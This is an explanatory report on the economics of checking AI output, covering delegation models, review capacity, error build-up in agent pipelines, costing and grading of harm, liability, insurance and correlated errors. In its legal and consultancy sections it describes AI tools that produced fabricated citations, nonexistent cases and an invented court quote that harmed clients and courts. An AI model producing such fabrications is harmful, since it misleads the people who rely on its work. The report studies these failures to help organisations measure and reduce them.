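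In this model, small differences in checking ability can produce very different behaviour. Suppose a worker gets the task right 75% of the time by hand, using one unit of effort, and a tool gets it right 65% of the time. Under the paper's illustrative settings, a worker whose checking ability is 0.35 on the model's scale should do everything by hand. At 0.36, the same worker should use the tool for everything and check each result with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. These checks find about 35% of the tool's errors, and the final work is right 74.3% of the time. The worker gains slightly because checking takes less effort than doing the task, but the employer loses because the work is less accurate than it was by hand.

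A better tool can also make the work worse. If the worker is a poor checker, with an ability of 0.1, they work by hand when the tool's success rate is 65%. When that rate rises to 70%, their best choice is to hand over every task and check none, because the effort saved now matters more to them than the extra failures. The share of tasks completed successfully then drops from 75% to 70%. In Lijo's model this cannot happen to a well-informed employee, whose total cost always falls when the tool improves. The results differ because Lijo's employee takes the whole loss into account, and because everyone in that model already uses the tool.

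The switch is sharp because the worker's payoff in the model changes in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is always none or all, apart from exact ties. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises steeply with heavy delegation, some workers delegate only part of their work and the transition becomes smoother, though workers with weak checking skills can still delegate too much. Overestimating the tool makes this over-delegation worse, while underestimating it leads more people to work by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI.

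These results are theoretical. Huang and colleagues use 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician to show how to estimate the model's inputs from real data, but they don't present this as a test. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI tool, and took about a third less time with the tool. The difference of two cases could easily be chance.

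Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, consider a different reason to check, the fear of losing customers. In their model, AI services buy answers from a language model, check them and resell them. Customers can't see how much a service checks, but they leave for good after a wrong answer. A service that cares only about today's sale doesn't check at all. If future sales matter enough, it checks, and does so more when a larger share of its customers have a lot to lose from a mistake.

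Their formula for the effect of checking has the same exponential form as Lijo's:

h = h₀ × exp(−βe)

Here h₀ is the error rate before checking, e is the effort spent on checking, β measures how effective that effort is, and h is the rate of wrong answers that reach customers, which corresponds to p × a. In the paper's numerical example, h₀ is 20%, β is 0.70 and effort levels off at about 1.97. The paper puts the remaining error rate below 2%, but its own formula gives 5.0%. Reaching 2% would take an effort of about 3.29, which would cost nearly three times as much under the paper's assumptions. The example also includes a more expensive language model with an initial error rate of 13%, which would still leave 3.3% at the same effort. The mistake does not affect the general result about customers with a lot to lose, but 5% is the figure to use when borrowing the example.

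### Better tools and human effort

An AI tool can reduce human effort even when people and their employer want the same outcome. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that has to choose a project. A person can work to identify good projects, and an AI tool identifies them on its own with probability E. The person's work is partly wasted when the tool succeeds, so a better tool gives the person less reason to work hard. The organisation then suffers when the tool fails, because the person has put in less effort.

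In their simplest example, where the tool decides whenever it has an answer, the person's chance of finding the best project is 1 − E. If both sides agree on which project is best, the organisation's payoff, as a share of the maximum, is

E + (1 − E)²

With no tool, the payoff is 100%. With a tool that succeeds half the time, the person also succeeds only half the time, and the payoff falls to 75%. It returns to 100% only when the tool is perfect. The example is extreme because a person working alone never fails, so the tool cannot improve the result. Athey and colleagues show that the organisation always prefers a better tool if human effort responds only weakly to the tool's quality. Whether a better tool backfires is therefore an empirical question.

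In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested it on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

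Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI, a perfect tool, a tool that was about 85% accurate or one that was about 75% accurate. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy, and the recruiters could try it on eight applications with feedback. The main results cover the next 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application than those with the 85% tool and followed its advice less often. This fits the prediction that people put in less effort when the tool is better. The recruiters with the 75% tool also scored higher on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in how often the two groups decided correctly was not statistically significant.

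Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical blog post, works out the share of correct decisions from the paper's regression results.

| Recruiters' tool | Tool alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, recruiters with either tool did slightly better than recruiters without one. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, instead says that the better tool led to worse decisions than no AI.

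Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done best by always following its advice. They were wrong in 25.6% of cases, while the tool was wrong in only 15%. Even if they accepted all its mistakes, they must have overruled correct advice in at least 10.6% of cases, which is at least two-fifths of their wrong decisions.

The basic formula, N × p × a × L, counts the tool's errors that people accept but omits the correct outputs that people change for the worse. Lijo's model also omits them, because it assumes that checking never raises a false alarm. Where people often overrule the tool, an organisation needs to add the number of these spoiled outputs multiplied by the cost of each.

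Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference between the groups. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so either the figures or the wording could have changed how hard people worked. Collins notes that the difference on the confidence-weighted score only just reached statistical significance, and expects the results on time and effort to hold up better than those on accuracy. The experiment seems to give reasonable evidence that people spend less time checking a tool they believe to be better, but weak evidence that the final work is worse as a result.

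### How trust changes with experience

People revise their beliefs about a tool as they see it succeed and fail, but most of these models treat those beliefs as fixed. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates this revision with artificial users who read answers from people and from ChatGPT and choose whether to accept, check or discard each one. The users keep a running tally of true and false answers for each type of source, with checked answers counting fully and unchecked ones at 30%. They check more on medical and financial questions, where mistakes matter more, and they have a limited supply of effort that partly recovers between sessions.

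The simulated users with a limited effort budget checked 34.5% of the answers. On medical and financial questions, 12.2% of their outcomes were bad, compared with 17.1% for users who accepted everything. Users with unlimited effort checked 70.2% of the answers and lowered the rate to 5.1%. Zerhoudi claims that the limited budget delivers 94% of the possible improvement, but by these figures it delivers 41%, or 4.9 of a possible 12 percentage points. No real users took part, and the 80% chance that a check correctly judges an answer is an input to the simulation.

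Users who accepted everything ended up with more accurate beliefs about their sources (average error 0.121) than users who sometimes checked (0.162). This is possible because the simulation gives users some information about every answer they accept, even without a check, and none about the answers they discard.

At work, an accepted error often goes unnoticed. Suppose an employee accepts 1,000 drafts without checking and 40 of them contain an error, but the employee notices only ten of these errors. A tally of the noticed errors would put the error rate at 1%, but the true rate is 4%. The employee then over-trusts the tool by a factor of four without any bias in reasoning. With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, acting on that belief would lose the employee about eight minutes a draft.

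## Limited review time and errors that pass from step to step

Lijo's employee can check each draft for as long as checking is worthwhile, but many reviewers have a fixed number of hours and more to read because AI tools let other people produce more. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper, uses cases like this to model what happens when the amount of work to review exceeds the time available.

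### When volume outgrows review time

Reviewers can examine every output properly only if

N × r ≤ C

where r is the time a proper review of one output takes and C is the reviewer time available in the period. Beyond that limit, they have to skip some outputs or spend less time on each, and either way they find a smaller share of the errors. The number of escaped errors is

N × p × (1 − d)

Here d covers all outputs, reviewed or not, so 1 − d equals the acceptance of errors (a). Once volume passes the review limit, d falls as N rises, so escaped errors grow faster than volume.

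Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month to review 12,000 drafts, at five minutes each. The tool is wrong 4% of the time, and a five-minute review finds 70% of errors. The number of drafts then triples to 36,000 a month.

| | Reviewer hours | Errors found | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 drafts, all reviewed | 1,000 | 336 | 144 |
| 36,000 drafts, three times the staff | 3,000 | 1,008 | 432 |
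| 36,000 drafts, same staff, a third reviewed | 1,000 | 336 | 1,104 |
| 36,000 drafts, same staff, all reviewed for a third of the time | 1,000 | 476 | 964 |

If volume triples and staffing stays the same, roughly seven times as many errors get past reviewers. The last row uses Koopman's exponential formula. If reviewers need a minute or two to understand a draft, reviewing every draft very briefly could be worse than reviewing a third of them properly.

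If the team reviews only a third of the drafts, it still finds 336 errors a month. A manager who tracks only the errors that reviewers catch would see no change. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, not the ones that escape review.

A more accurate tool may not compensate for the extra volume. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The increase can be much larger if the number of staff is fixed. If the tool's error rate fell from 4% to 2% and the team reviewed a third of the 36,000 drafts, 552 errors would escape, nearly four times the original 144. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring the number back to 144.

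Hiring more reviewers may only postpone a shortage of review time. If the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once delays the shortage by 2.6 years. At 15% growth, the delay is about five years. To keep up indefinitely, staff numbers must grow by at least the same percentage as the workload.

This argument is meant for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material, whereas a company can limit how many drafts it sends to its reviewers. Naito also calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, so an organisation has to find its own limit, for instance by planting known errors in drafts and recording the volume at which reviewers start to miss more of them.

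### Patent examiners with less time

A study unrelated to AI tools gives strong evidence that reviewers approve more when they have less time. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners at the United States patent office through nearly 1.2 million applications. The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise in grade, and each promotion cuts the time per application by about 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at one of the lowest grades and 23.4 at the highest in the study.

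Frakes and Wasserman compared each patent examiner with their own earlier record. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within a technical field. When the time allotted for review fell by about half, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 19 percentage points, or by 10 after allowing for the examiner's growing experience. The overall grant rate was 68%.

The extra decisions favored granting because an examiner must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. After promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness. Obviousness rejections take a lot of time to prepare. The patents they granted were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

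The study does not identify which patents were invalid. It assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. Some promotions also let examiners sign off decisions without a superior, but grant rates rose even after promotions that did not. If every additional grant was a mistake, the shorter reviews led to 10 to 19 more wrong grants per 100 applications. This figure is a share of all applications, so it is not an estimate of *a*. The effect of cutting 20 hours from a patent examination is weak evidence for the effect of cutting three minutes from the review of a letter.

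### How errors build up in a chain

So far we have considered only escaped errors that affect a single output. Now suppose an AI tool updates its summary of each customer's case after every contact by rewriting the previous version. A wrong delivery address in one version can then persist in all the later ones.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, a theoretical preprint, give a formula for such chains. Let m be the share of summaries that are wrong after one step. After the next step the share is

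p + (1 − p)(1 − d)m

The first term counts new errors. The second counts summaries that gain no new error but were already wrong and not repaired. The probability that a step repairs an inherited error is d.

In the long run the share stops changing, so the expression equals m. Moving the terms with m to one side gives m × (p + d − pd) = p, and therefore

m = p / (p + d − pd)

The table assumes an error rate of 2% per step and a correct first input.

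| Chance of repair (d) | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Even a perfect check of inherited errors leaves 2% of the summaries wrong, because a step can still add an error of its own after its input is checked. Removing these new errors requires checking the finished output. If a person reviewed the final summaries and found 70% of the errors, 0.6% of the summaries would still be wrong in the last row and about 5% in the row for 10%.

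When errors are rare, the long-run share depends mostly on the ratio of the error rate, p, to the chance of repair, d. With p at 2% and d at 10%, halving p lowers the share from 17% to 9.2%, and doubling d instead lowers it to 9.3%. If a better tool halves p, but d also halves because people see so few errors, the share stays at about 17%.

### When another check is worth its cost

For a single step, Anand and Singh show that a better check pays if its extra cost is no more than

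L × (1 − p) × m × (increase in d)

where m is the share of inputs that are already wrong. The factor 1 − p appears because a repair achieves nothing if the step then makes a new error. With an impact of £40, an error rate of 2% and 17% of inputs wrong, raising d from 10% to 50% is worth up to £2.66 per output.

A check at every step is worth more because later steps then receive fewer wrong inputs, so the organisation should compare long-run error shares. Here the share falls from 17% to 3.9%, which saves about £5.20 per output if people act on every version. Raising d again, from 50% to 90%, lowers the share only to 2.2% and saves about 68p. Most of the remaining errors are new, so better checks of inherited errors can save very little more.

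Anand and Singh tested their formulas on data simulated from the same model, so the close match between formulas and data confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about working AI systems.

### Where real chains differ

In practice, error rates may rise after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. In one study, a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty could explain part of that gap, since hard tasks cause more errors throughout. It can't explain the result of another study, in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history.

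If a step makes a new error with probability p when its input is correct and with a higher probability p′ when its input is wrong, the long-run share becomes

m = p / (p + d(1 − p′))

If p is 2% and p′ is 40%, the share is 6.3% instead of 3.9% when d is 50%, and 25% instead of 17% when d is 10%.

The chance of repair is also unlikely to be constant, and agents may repair few of their own errors. Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response removed the faulty information completely, and agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

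These figures cannot be used to estimate d because the sample includes only failed runs, and runs in which an agent fully repaired its error would mostly have succeeded. No human has yet checked the annotations against the same instructions.

Many workflows branch, so one wrong output may feed several others, or an agent may receive the same fact by two routes and notice a conflict. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Groups without a hierarchy completed 53% of their tasks because an alternative path preserved the evidence, while agents arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

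Some errors cannot be repaired once an agent has sent a payment or an email. The steady-state formula counts wrong outputs but leaves out this permanent damage. It may also describe a state that few workflows reach. A survey of 86 deployed systems, also cited by Wang and colleagues, found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. For those systems, the table's columns for five and ten steps are more relevant than the steady-state value.

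### People overseeing a coding agent

A person's intervention helps only if they find the error. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, more than named any other problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people miss such bugs. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but contained a "silent" defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

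Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. They left the other 43 in the work they handed in, so acceptance (a) was 61%. The table shows how far their checks got.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Received the faulty code | 71 |
| Did more than run the compulsory test | 65 |
| Investigated a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
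| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted investigation. If any effort beyond the compulsory test counts as a check, and an error counts as found only if the participant fixed it, the unchecked share (u) was only 8% and the detection probability (d) was 43%. Most of the defects therefore escaped because the checks were poor. Many participants reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code, and these checks often could not reveal the defect. Requiring a check beyond the compulsory test every time would have caught only about three more defects if the added checks had been no better than the others.

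Participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. An organisation therefore can't find escaped errors by asking its staff how sure they are. The share of silent defects fixed rose with programming experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

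Halfway through, the participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks exposed the defect and more participants recognised it, though they were no more likely than before to do extra checks. Some of the improvement may reflect practice, and one participant reported suspecting a trap. Greater care may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct output came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people.

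Acceptance at work could be higher or lower than 61%. Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were wrong. Errors are rarer at work, so the low-prevalence effect could make acceptance higher there. But at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, so acceptance could be lower on real work. The result also depends heavily on the defect, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

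Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent repairing the code, so longer checks may not fully explain the better result. But a reviewer who spends 10.8 minutes on each output can handle only about half as many as one who spends 5.8.

An agent's accuracy alone does not show how much review time it will need. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review for 29.6% of its work and the other for 39.2%, about a third more.

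## What an accepted error costs

In the customer-service example, each escaped error cost £40 on average. To estimate this impact (L), a company has to add up several costs that rarely appear in the same budget.

### The parts of L

Somebody has to find and repair the error later. The error may do direct harm, for instance when the company pays out too much. The company may also owe compensation or a penalty, and it may lose the trust of people who hear about the mistake. The table splits the £40 into these parts, again with invented figures.

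| Part of the cost | Escaped errors that cause it | Cost when it occurs | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing the error | 50% | £12 | £6 |
| Direct loss, such as an overpaid refund | 20% | £60 | £12 |
| Compensation or penalty | 10% | £50 | £5 |
| Lost trust, when a customer leaves | 2% | £850 | £17 |
| Total | | | £40 |

Lost trust is the largest part of L here and the hardest to measure, because customers who leave rarely explain why. If 3% rather than 2% of errors drove a customer away, L would be £48.50.

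The company also has to decide whose losses to include. If an error leaves a customer £60 short and the company later repays it, the total loss is £60, and counting both sums would double it. The table includes only the company's losses, so it leaves out the afternoon a customer spends on the phone.

### Delay and irreversible steps

Suppose a reply promises a refund of £200 to a customer who is owed £20. Staff time costs £24 an hour, as before.

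| When someone finds the error | What it takes to put right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply goes out | Two minutes of editing | £0.80 |
| The next day, before payment | A 15-minute call to apologise | £6 |
| A week later, after payment | 30 minutes of work and £180 written off | £192 |
| Three months later, after staff have reused the reply for 40 customers | The same for each customer | £7,680 |

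Delay raises the cost mainly because of what happens in the meantime. If the company had not yet paid after a week, the error might still cost only £6. If it had paid the £180 but the customer returned it, the error would cost £12. Some errors cannot be repaired, such as sending an email that reveals a person's address to someone dangerous.

In a documented Australian case, errors also became much more expensive after publication. In December 2024 the government's employment department hired the accounting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Before delivering the work, Deloitte's staff used AI tools to complete citations and shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte wrote in a letter, later released by the Department of Finance, that its own review had corrected some but not all of the resulting errors. At that stage, staff could have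 discovered that a cited book did not exist by searching a library catalogue for a few minutes.

The final report is dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist asked about four suspicious sources, and Fortune (2025) reports that the document also contained a fabricated quote from a court judgment. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back on 8 September, that Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review, and that the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte paid the refund, which was about 22% of the original contract value of roughly A$440,000.

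Besides the refund, Deloitte had to pay for the review, and it may have lost future work. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The direct harm may have been small, since the firm maintains that the corrections did not change any finding or recommendation.

### How clinicians graded harm in NOHARM

When an error could injure someone, an organisation can grade the harm instead of pricing it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this for medical advice from AI in *First, do NOHARM*, a preprint revised in mid-2026. They wrote 100 cases based on questions doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

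Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9:

- 7 to 9 means that the doctor should take the action. Leaving it out could cause mild harm at 7, moderate harm at 8 and severe harm at 9.
- 4 to 6 means that the action is uncertain, so neither choice counts as harmful.
- 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not take the action. Taking it could cause mild harm at 3, moderate harm at 2 and severe harm at 1.

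An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An AI grader then compared each tool's written advice with the ratings. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

The main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

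For comparison, recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a severe omission was possible only in those cases. If all of a system's severe errors were omissions, the best system would have made one in about 8% of those cases, and the worst in about two-thirds. The 37% is not the baseline in this model, because doctors who work without AI still treat their patients.

These results are error rates by severity. They would equal rates of escaped errors only if doctors followed the advice exactly and added nothing, so that acceptance (a) was 1. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm to real patients. Their grader also often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway.

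### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary references without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the plans against the same ratings.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between those who used AI and those who didn't, but physicians chose whether to use it, so differences in skill or case difficulty could explain part of that gap. The main outcome was a score that combined correct and complete advice, weighted by severity, so it does not measure how many severe errors AI prevented.

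Physicians using AI scored lower than the leading models alone. In the 222 cases where they exchanged messages with GPT-5.4, they sent an average of 1.8 messages and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone.

The physicians in the NOHARM trial therefore lost points by ignoring good advice, whereas the earlier trials tested whether physicians would accept planted errors. The trial does not report how often physicians adopted a harmful recommendation, so it gives no estimate of a.

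### Severity weights can reverse a ranking

The NOHARM score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. With such weights, a tool that makes fewer errors can be more harmful than one that makes more. Wu and colleagues report no such reversal, so the table uses two invented tools, each tested on 1,000 cases, and adds up their weighted errors.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
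| Mild errors | 100 | 30 |
| Moderate errors | 10 | 20 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 10 |
| All errors | 112 | 60 |
| Weighted total (1:8:24) | 228 | 430 |
| Weighted total (1:2:3) | 126 | 100 |

Tool B makes about half as many errors as tool A, but its weighted total is nearly twice as high. With the flatter weights in the last row, tool B has the lower total.

The weights given to mild and severe errors can determine which tool an organisation buys. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because slight changes to them left the ranking of models stable. They did not ask clinicians whether one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. An organisation that cannot measure losses in money or hours should try several sets of weights and distrust a ranking that changes between reasonable sets.

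### Why known cases cannot give an average

The best public record of AI mistakes and their consequences is researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, a drop Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools.

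Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October. Of the 587 entries that involved lawyers, 158 recorded a sum of money. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, but the figures mix penalties with awards of legal fees.

The $3,000 figure is a poor estimate of the average cost of an invented citation. Almost three-quarters of the 587 entries record no sum, so the median over all of them would be zero if a blank means that nobody had to pay. The database also leaves out most errors that cost nothing. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track all the fake citations people file. An error appears there only after someone has noticed it and a court has written about it.

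Leaving out harmless errors makes the average too high, but leaving out undiscovered ones can make it too low. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. A client who loses because of a weak argument may never learn that AI wrote it. The fall in new cases is similarly ambiguous, because the remaining errors may be harder for courts to notice.

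A company can avoid part of this problem by tracing what happened after each error in a random sample of its own escaped errors. If 28 of 40 sampled errors cost nothing, ten cost £20 each and two cost £700 each, the average is £40. A complaints log that contained only the 12 costly errors would give an average of about £133. A sample of 40 is still small, so the average would rise to £57.50 if one of the harmless errors had cost £700 instead, and the sample will usually include none of the rare, very large losses.

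### Who bears the loss

An error may harm someone other than the person who skipped the check. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a defence lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself.

When the court questioned the citations, the lawyer filed two more documents containing false ones. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which lost the case without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing attorney who had uncovered the problem. The penalties were so severe mainly because he kept filing false citations after the court challenged them.

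An accepted error can harm people who had no part in accepting it, which economists call an externality. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that fake citations distract them from the merits of cases. A court's own mistake can also harm the parties. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and fictitious people. An appeals court later threw out an injunction in the case and sent the dispute to another judge.

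A company whose customers bear part of the loss has too little reason to check, like an employee whose mistakes take up another department's time. The customer-service company's break-even error rate was about 2%. Suppose each escaped error also costs customers £60 on average, bringing the total loss to £100, or 250 minutes of staff time. The break-even rate then falls to 2/(250 − 2), or about 0.8%. For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the best checking time under Lijo's formula is 2 × ln(2%/0.8%), or about 1.8 minutes per draft. If the company counts only its own losses, it has no financial reason to check.

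Legal liability can correct this by making the company pay for its customers' losses, but it works fully only if customers notice the errors and claim compensation. If they recover a third of their losses, each error costs the company £60 and its break-even rate falls only to about 1.4%. The company or person at fault must also be able to pay. The New York judge cut the fees the lawyer had to pay by 10%, largely because the lawyer worked alone and had limited means.

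Insurance can weaken the incentive again, because a company that pays a fixed premium and claims back every loss has little financial reason to check. An insurer can restore that reason by charging more after a claim, requiring checks, or making the company pay the first part of each loss, called an excess. Even a small excess would leave the company to pay for all its £40 errors, so insurance mainly affects how carefully it guards against large losses.

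Some commercial insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their contracts, according to the trade publication Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced several optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Its product liability form, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A broader form for general liability also excludes personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

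Before these changes, a policy could cover an AI error without mentioning AI. The law firm Fenwick cites cyber insurance for data breaches and technology errors-and-omissions insurance for software failures. It says insurers now sometimes cover AI explicitly but more often exclude it.

The new general liability exclusions matter little for a wrong refund or a faulty consultancy report, because these errors cause purely financial losses, which general liability policies usually don't cover anyway. A company would have to check its professional indemnity policy instead. If it assumes cover that it doesn't have, its estimate of L will be too low.

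### The objection to pricing harm

Some people object that an injury or a wrongly refused benefit should not have a price. If a hospital converts every effect of an AI tool into money and adds them up, enough saved minutes can outweigh a patient's death. The total also doesn't show that the staff save the time while the patient bears the harm.

One reply is to set a separate limit for each type of harm. A hospital could estimate its financial losses in pounds and also set a limit of one expected severe error a year that staff accept. If it produces 20,000 AI summaries a year and staff accept 20% of severe errors, the rate of severe errors must be no higher than 1 in 4,000 summaries. By the rule of three, the hospital would need to audit about 12,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support a claim that it meets this rate.

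Limits don't remove the trade-off completely. A hospital that declines to prevent one more severe error a year for £300,000 has still decided that preventing it is not worth that much. But it has to make that decision openly, and it cannot offset the error with time saved elsewhere.

The limit should also account for the baseline. If doctors without the tool would make three severe errors a year on the same work, a limit of one would rule out a tool that reduced the number to two. The hospital could instead require that the tool never increase severe harm, and set the absolute limit as a target for later versions.

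## Shared errors and rare large losses

Expected loss is an average, and a limit of one expected severe error a year also applies to an average. Two AI tools can have the same average and very different worst months. Suppose two departments each act on 1,000 AI outputs a month, of which an average of 20 (2%) are wrong. In one department the errors are unrelated, and nearly every month has between 11 and 29 of them. In the other, half the months have about seven errors or fewer, but roughly one month in thirty has more than 100. If every error costs the same, both departments have the same expected loss, but the second needs more money in reserve and enough staff to repair 100 mistakes in a single month.

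### How correlation widens the spread

Error correlation (ρ) measures how strongly errors in different decisions tend to occur together. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 either every decision is wrong or none is.

To see its effect, count each of n decisions as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of one decision, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these n variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of decisions. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and each has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of errors is therefore

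np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 2%, np(1 − p) is 19.6. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 4.4 errors. If ρ is 0.05, the last bracket is about 51 and the standard deviation is 31.6 errors. This small correlation has a large effect because it applies to almost a million ordered pairs of decisions.

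High volume doesn't remove this variation. The customer-service company should expect 4,000 wrong drafts a month out of 100,000. The standard deviation would be 62 if errors were independent, but about 620 if the correlation between them were 0.001.

The formula also works with the average correlation when some pairs are more strongly correlated than others. But it gives only the variance, and very different patterns of errors can have the same variance. The table compares three invented departments. In the middle column, the error rate varies from month to month, following a beta distribution. In the last column, all outputs fail together about once in 1,000 months.

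| | Independent errors | Drifting error rate | Rare total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average errors a month | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Errors in a middling month | 20 | 7 | 19 |
| Chance of more than 100 errors | almost none | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | almost none | almost none | 0.1% |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author company preprint, applies the classical result that correlations between pairs of errors cannot determine how often three or more errors occur together.

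A company can estimate ρ from its regular audits. If it checks 200 drafts a month and 4% are wrong, the monthly error count would have a variance of 7.7 if errors were independent. If the actual variance is twice that, then 1 + 199ρ = 2 and ρ is about 0.005. For all 100,000 drafts, the standard deviation of the number of errors would be almost 1,400. The estimate won't reflect any kind of failure that did not happen during the audited months.

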